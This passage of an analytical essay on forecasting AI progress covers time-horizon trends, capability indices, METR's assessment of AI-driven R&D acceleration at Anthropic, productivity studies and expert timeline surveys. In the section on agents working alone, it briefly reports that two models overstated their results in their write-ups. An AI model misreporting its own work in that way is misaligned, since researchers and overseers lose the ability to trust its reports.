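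The results also depend more on statistical choices when there are few hard tasks. In March METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed older ones less. METR later warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer tasks, but these are expensive to time. If three experts each spend 160 hours on a task, METR has paid for twelve working weeks to time that one task. In practice, the times for long tasks are more often guessed.

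Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon works for very long tasks. Debugging a failing test is work for one person, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. A commenter on Todd's article adds that being able to finish multi-week tasks does not make a junior developer ready to direct a million-line project.

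### One extrapolation, four dates

A working month is about 167 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, AI needs about 2.1 more doublings to reach month-long tasks at 50 per cent success. For 80 per cent success, a reasonable starting point is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 whose horizon was about 4 hours, which leaves 5.4 doublings.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Month-long tasks if doubling takes 4.3 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
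|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40 hours, September 2026 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80 per cent | 4 hours, April 2026 | March 2028 | June 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by five months at 50 per cent success and by fifteen months at 80 per cent. The success rate matters at least as much, and a planner should choose it according to the harm a failure would do. A twofold error in the starting horizon moves the date by a further doubling time. A regulator that took five years to set up, starting in January 2027, would open after all four dates.

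The 80 per cent row assumes that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at the same pace. METR says the two trends are very similar. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed early in 2026 that the newest models were well above the older trend line at 50 per cent success but on or near the one at 80 per cent. Noise in the 50 per cent estimates could explain much of that difference.

### Building a capabilities index

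Time horizons come from one suite of mostly technical tasks. An index can draw on many more tests, but first it has to put them on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models of different ability can all score 0 per cent on a hard test or 100 per cent on an easy one. Each benchmark can therefore separate models only during the short period when their scores fall between those extremes.

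The solution is to use models that have taken several tests to link those tests together. Epoch AI's mathematics index, for example, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results at once. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises to 73 per cent if the model's ability is one unit higher, and to 99.8 per cent if it is six units higher. Beyond that point, the question is almost useless for measuring the model's ability, and harder questions are needed.

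The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Whether ten points represent the same real improvement near the top of the scale as near the bottom depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a straight line on the chart is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's internal index, which uses a different mix of tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year would therefore mean a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's January estimate for the 50 per cent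 horizon. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent, since both rely heavily on coding and related technical work.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from the machine-learning coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

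| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and change once, when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one bend | Can change once, at a date the data select |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a rate that depends on the exponent |
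| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Heads for infinity at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit old data closely, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early AI models, measured its error on models released over the next six months, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process.

On the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not concentrated on in training, and it has only about a year of data from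 before reasoning models.

Planners can cope with a one-off change of pace far more easily than with continuing acceleration, so the shape of the best-performing curve matters more to them than the finding that progress accelerated. Epoch AI's result mildly favours the one-off change. Several of the constantly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and the researchers who drew the separate lines already knew when reasoning models had appeared. The test also predates the models of autumn 2026.

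### Telling a break from a blip

A break in trend is a lasting change, so one model above the trend line is not enough to establish it, because individual models always scatter around the line. Suppose an index gains 14 points a year, a leading model comes out every two months, and scores typically fall within three points of the line. If the pace doubles, the next model will be 2.3 points above the old trend, which is within the scatter. The one after will be 4.7 points above it, close to where a one-off jump of five points would have put it. An analyst could not tell the two apart with much confidence until about eight months after the change, when the faster pace would have put scores 9.3 points above the old trend and a one-off jump would have left them five points above it.

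Mythos Preview is an example of how one company can exceed its own trend without speeding up progress at the frontier. It represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates of its ECI score put it roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were that it was a fluke, that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or that the company had used an unusually large amount of training compute.

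METR has since estimated that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The shape of the trend is still disputable, even with data from more models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) modelled the same points as a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, and found that this also fitted quite well. An official who wants to know how fast the next model will improve would get a different answer from each fit.

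### Tidy tasks and messy work

The main objection to all these trends is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the agents never have to work with anyone else, seldom have limited resources and rarely face consequences for a mistake. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

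METR accepts most of Witkin's premises. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people it times are more like new hires who don't know the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. But METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Witkin therefore goes too far, because the chart could still be good evidence about how quickly the amount of work AI can do is growing, even though it is poor evidence about how much AI can do today.

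Data from inside AI companies offer a better check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. The lower two rows of the table are rough calculations from those rates, using METR's type of curve and treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
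| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These are real tasks, but the mix of tasks can change. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from researchers changing what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The success rate will go up as staff learn which tasks suit an agent, but delegating harder tasks will bring it down.

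Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He puts the 80 per cent horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

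Part of the gap comes from whose completion time is used to measure a task. Naam acknowledges that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR hires, and that *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, expected real work to lag. His benchmark figures are also converted from an index rather than measured directly.

His claim about growth is the more important one, and whether it holds depends heavily on the success rate used. In the rough calculation above, the 80 per cent horizon barely changed in seven months, which supports him. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80 per cent figures are less reliable because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Still, the pattern is plausible if agents are learning to do some long jobs but continue to fail unpredictably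 at short ones.

If performance on real work is improving as fast as performance on the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 22 months at 4.3 months each. A safety regulator could then treat the METR chart as an early warning, with real work lagging by roughly two years. If reliable performance on real work is improving much more slowly, the lag will keep growing, and the dates extrapolated above will be a poor guide to when a company can leave its research to AI.

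Much depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment. Performance is uneven even within technical work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those writing code for the systems that run its models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

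METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies find it harder to train AI for such work, and for choosing research directions, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

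## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The case for sudden progress depends on how much faster AI research goes when people use AI, rather than on what an AI can do in tests. An agent that chooses poor research directions can still bring the next model sooner if it does enough routine work for researchers who choose good ones. A regulator can keep planning from the recent trend if AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and that figure hardly changes for years. But if it rises from 1.2 to 2 to 4 in successive years, the feedback loop is under way, and extending the recent trend will give misleading forecasts.

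People quote figures for two different kinds of AI speedup. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise one worker's output, while acceleration is the factor by which a company's overall progress has sped up. An engineer can honestly report a tenfold uplift at a company whose progress has hardly accelerated.

### From one worker to a whole company

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 2.5 + 20, or 22.5 hours, so output rises about 1.8-fold. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 20 hours would remain, so output could at most double. More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of the original work by a factor s, and research still needs the same mix of work as before,

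overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 8 times | 12 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10 |

Once AI is much faster than people at some part of AI research, making it even faster at that part adds little to the overall speed of research, but extending the same help to more of the work adds a lot.

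Workers can also overestimate the gain on tasks that AI helps with. An engineer who uses an agent to make a chart in one hour instead of ten may report a tenfold gain, even though nobody would have thought the chart worth ten hours without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test. If the gain is really fourfold, Anthropic should be just as happy to give up AI entirely and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

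Even if every researcher's output doubled, the company's progress might not, because researchers share a limited stock of chips for experiments and some of each year's progress comes from training models on more compute. If better software and more compute each account for half of progress, as Forethought assumed in its simulations, doubling the pace of software progress makes total progress only 1.5 times as fast. The company would have to triple the pace of software progress to double the total.

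The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision reached 26 per cent in August. This share does not measure uplift or acceleration. If AI did 26 per cent of the original work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

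### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, attempts to measure that acceleration from inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's evaluators did the work of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the investigation. They held about 15 interviews. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi lists the data they could use, including training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, code output, spending on agents and the test scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training three of those models between July and October.

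METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| What METR considered | Pace relative to the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
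| All the evidence, including what METR could not publish | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The main result means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The interval beside it accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method, which the second row shows matters about as much as the noise. A planner should therefore use METR's overall range. At the low end of that range, three years of progress at the new pace equal about four at the old pace, which most regulators could absorb, while at the high end they equal nine.

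The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger when unreleased models are included. thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, someone could argue that there was a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no lasting change of pace. A document that Anthropic released with its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Even with those models, dprkay's alternative fit gives a slope only 1.63 times as steep as before, which would give a regulator somewhat more time.

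METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain this was. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true effect could be slightly larger, since Anthropic's staff were already using some AI in the earlier period.

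METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the even split between compute and software assumed earlier implies that the pace of Anthropic's software progress roughly tripled. Nobody outside the company knows the true shares, but almost any plausible split implies that software progress sped up by more than the headline figure.

Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

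METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding doesn't settle the dispute over whether automated researchers would run short of compute, because a company can have enough chips to keep progressing but too few to keep accelerating. Anthropic redacted the analysis that might have shown whether this is true of Anthropic.

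### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Acceleration is measured here as a ratio, so a slow starting rate makes it larger. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. The figure for all developers is consistent with that, at 1.4 compared with Anthropic's 1.9. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make part of its acceleration an artefact. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide.

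In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes a more specific version of this objection. He or she argues that only OpenAI's models accounted for the frontier's acceleration in 2024, which came when the company began training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled the frontier's pace, it should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has doubled only once. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same improvement in training, arriving a year or so later.

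METR partly agrees, since it thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. But it also thinks that AI's contribution has grown since then and now accounts for most of the acceleration. These views fit slightly awkwardly with the straight line that METR drew through the scores since October 2025. If the pace has been constant all year, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. This could have happened, because the easiest gains from a new kind of training come first. The pace could also still be rising, with too few models scored to show it.

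OpenAI provides a further check, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. Its internal index has recently risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's has since late 2024. The comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a second doubling at OpenAI. That fits a late change in Anthropic's training better than it fits AI assistance. METR saw evidence that others outside Anthropic cannot see, so its 80 per cent figure should not be dismissed. Still, the public evidence alone supports a speed-up at Anthropic more strongly than it supports the claim that AI caused four-fifths of it.

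More data should help separate the explanations. If better training caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's index should keep rising at a roughly constant rate until those gains run out. If AI assistance caused it, the rate should increase as the assistants improve, and OpenAI should speed up as well.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work may have sped up less, and Epoch AI gave the same warning about the 2024 acceleration. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest ones harder to compare. A faster rise in AECI is good evidence that coding agents will soon be stronger, but weaker evidence that they will be better at deciding what to research.

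### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's work, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not have settled the argument, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed to some extent, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

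Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of them matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

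He makes a good argument for keeping particular research techniques secret, but it is less convincing for overall figures, such as how quickly the company's algorithms are becoming more efficient. Outsiders need those figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort, and the figures would help a rival much less than a description of the techniques would. The argument also doesn't apply to a government that reads the full report in confidence, and thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

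Because of the redactions, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement and independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. During the investigation, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion about that.

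In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters when a company has tied a threshold to the number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it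 plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Trials, surveys and lines of code

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up a worker. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. With AI, the tasks took 19 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

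The trial's result is now out of date because it used models from before agents improved greatly. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut task times by about 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help a great deal. If this reluctance keeps growing, randomised trials will become hard to run at the time when measuring the effect matters most.

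The first trial's more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. That makes surveys hard to trust, including one METR (2026) published in May. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. An early look at respondents' public output suggested that the highest answers were too high. Asking about value is still better than asking about speed, because quick work that was hardly worth doing counts for less.

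Staff at Anthropic give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In principle, both this figure and the lower one could be right. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of 2. But the staff were describing their work as a whole, so some exaggeration seems likely.

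More formal surveys at Anthropic have had problems too. Sixteen employees who assessed Claude Opus 4.6 estimated productivity gains of 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. In May METR (2026) reviewed the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it showed little about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey.

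Records of finished work offer evidence of speedup that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift factor above 2. He presented this as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

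One such model assumes that extra code can partly make up for less of other kinds of work. In this model, research output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of the total work. The estimated speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of researchers' work is coding. If coding is half of the work, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8). If coding is a third, it gives twice as much (the cube root of 8).

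The stricter formula at the start of this section rules out an eightfold rise. If coding was half of the work and every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work, the output of code can at most double, as a commenter on Kwa's post points out. So either coding can substitute for other work to some extent, or much of the new code adds little. Another comment supports the second explanation, suggesting that teams can try more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but don't find good ones any more often. Kwa's argument depends mostly on his assumption of equal quality, which seems too generous given Anthropic's own warning.

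### What agents achieve on their own

Tests from 2026 make AI look less impressive as a researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method and compared the results with a recent method developed by people. The first two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method, and both had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are a weaker test of invention.

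In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both of the resulting studies.

Neither test contradicts METR's finding at Anthropic. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. measured what agents achieve without guidance, whereas METR measured the progress of a company whose researchers choose the questions and use AI to answer them faster. An agent that can do all the engineering for a study but can't judge whether the study is any good would do poor research alone, but could still be very useful to researchers. METR also reported that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. In addition, the tests used released models, and Anthropic's staff had stronger ones by October.

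The two tests do count against the stronger claim that AI will soon double Anthropic's pace again because it has already done so once. If the first doubling came from making half of the research work almost instant, better coding agents would add very little, and the pace would level off at about twice the original until AI could also choose good questions and recognise bad results. METR saw no such bottleneck in the figures for algorithms, compute and data, but human judgement may be one, and it would be hard to detect from benchmark scores.

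Abrupt progress could still be a danger after a levelling-off. In the same example, an AI that learned to do half of the remaining work just as quickly would double the pace again, and one that learned to do nine-tenths of it would make research 20 times as fast as it was without AI, if there were enough compute. A regulator that watched only the company's overall pace might see little change in the year just before that happened. Repeating tests like Epoch AI's on each company's unreleased models, with methods too new to be in the models' training data, would give the regulator a better chance of anticipating the speed-up.

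## What experts forecast and how their forecasts have fared

Getting a date from trends and speed-up estimates requires judgement about, for example, how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company can do without its programmers, or whether one doubling of the pace will lead to another. For these judgements, governments have mostly relied on AI researchers, economists, experienced forecasters and the AI companies, whose answers differ by decades. But the dates of many of their shorter-range forecasts have passed since early 2025, so it is now possible to check which way they tend to be wrong.

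### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the combined forecast from 774 answers was a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, a smaller group had given 50 per cent dates of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation.

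These answers are now mainly of historical interest because the respondents had never used a reasoning model. Officials still encounter them often because, as late as early 2026, Sarma and colleagues had no newer large survey to cite.

The answers Grace and colleagues received depended heavily on how they phrased the question. They asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the probabilities. The first group's forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. People probably build their estimates around the numbers in the question because they don't already have a full probability distribution in mind. Even 34 years is shorter than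 the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers really had changed their minds.

The order of the questions may partly explain the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents were asked about four specific jobs and then asked to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

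Each respondent supplied only three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that both steps involve judgement. An average can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other half were sure it wouldn't arrive this century, the average would show a 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2035 and the same chance by the end of the century.

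AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer survey, which the group ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year given for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042, and the year for full automation moved from 2116 to 2098. About 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names.

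The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in a little over two years. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. Two large moves in the same direction suggest that researchers were catching up with events and would give an earlier date again today. But two moves are not many, and the date for full automation moved later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier.

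A small poll from October 2026 fits that guess. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. But the poll's definition of AGI only requires matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a far lower standard than HLMI. And 52 per cent of the same researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with so many of them expecting it soon or thinking it already exists.

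### Panels, markets and company leaders

People who publish at AI conferences aren't necessarily good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, therefore set up a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers new questions in waves.

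*Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, from late 2025, reports that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario AI does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer without help. The experts gave 28 per cent to a slow scenario, in which AI is little more than a useful assistant, and 49 per cent to something in between. A commenter on the announcement argued that the institute behind the panel had significantly misreported the answers to this question, so the 23 per cent should be read with some caution. The rapid scenario also combines abilities that may arrive years apart, since AI could surpass every programmer well before it finds a new cure for cancer.

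The institute also worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago on a separate survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. The economists gave a similar rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. If it came true, they expected 59.3 per cent of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with about 61.9 per cent now. They thought nearly everyone who now works or looks for work would continue to do so even if AI could do years of research in days. That is roughly what people would predict if they expected AI's capabilities to advance much faster than its adoption.

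LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about when AGI would arrive. AGI was defined as AI that beats the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. The median answer was 2050, as Jason Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), an article on whether anyone will be able to score AGI forecasts.

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms have given much earlier dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, based on combined forecasts from Metaculus, where users compete for accuracy, and the prediction market Manifold. A few months later, Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s.

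| Who | When asked | Milestone | 50 per cent date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI authors | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI authors | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI authors | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Metaculus and Manifold users | Late 2025 | AGI, various definitions | 2030 | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
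| LEAP panel | Spring 2026 | AI better than top experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks | 2050 | Lee |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| AI researchers, Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI equal to a well-trained person at many tasks | 2029 to 2031 | Playtech |

Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts. LEAP's milestone is harder than most of the others, but not obviously harder than HLMI, which also covers physical work. Even so, the LEAP panel gave a later date than AI authors had given for HLMI 16 months earlier. The choice of respondents seems to matter at least as much as the definition. People who choose to forecast AI on a public platform are probably keener on AI than the average expert on a panel.

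Company leaders give the earliest dates. The AI Futures forecasters note that the boldest leaders, at Anthropic and OpenAI, had named 2027 and 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in an October 2026 speech to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He introduces the text in *Import AI 477* by saying that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026). Anthropic profits if people believe this, but Clark also sees models that the public doesn't.

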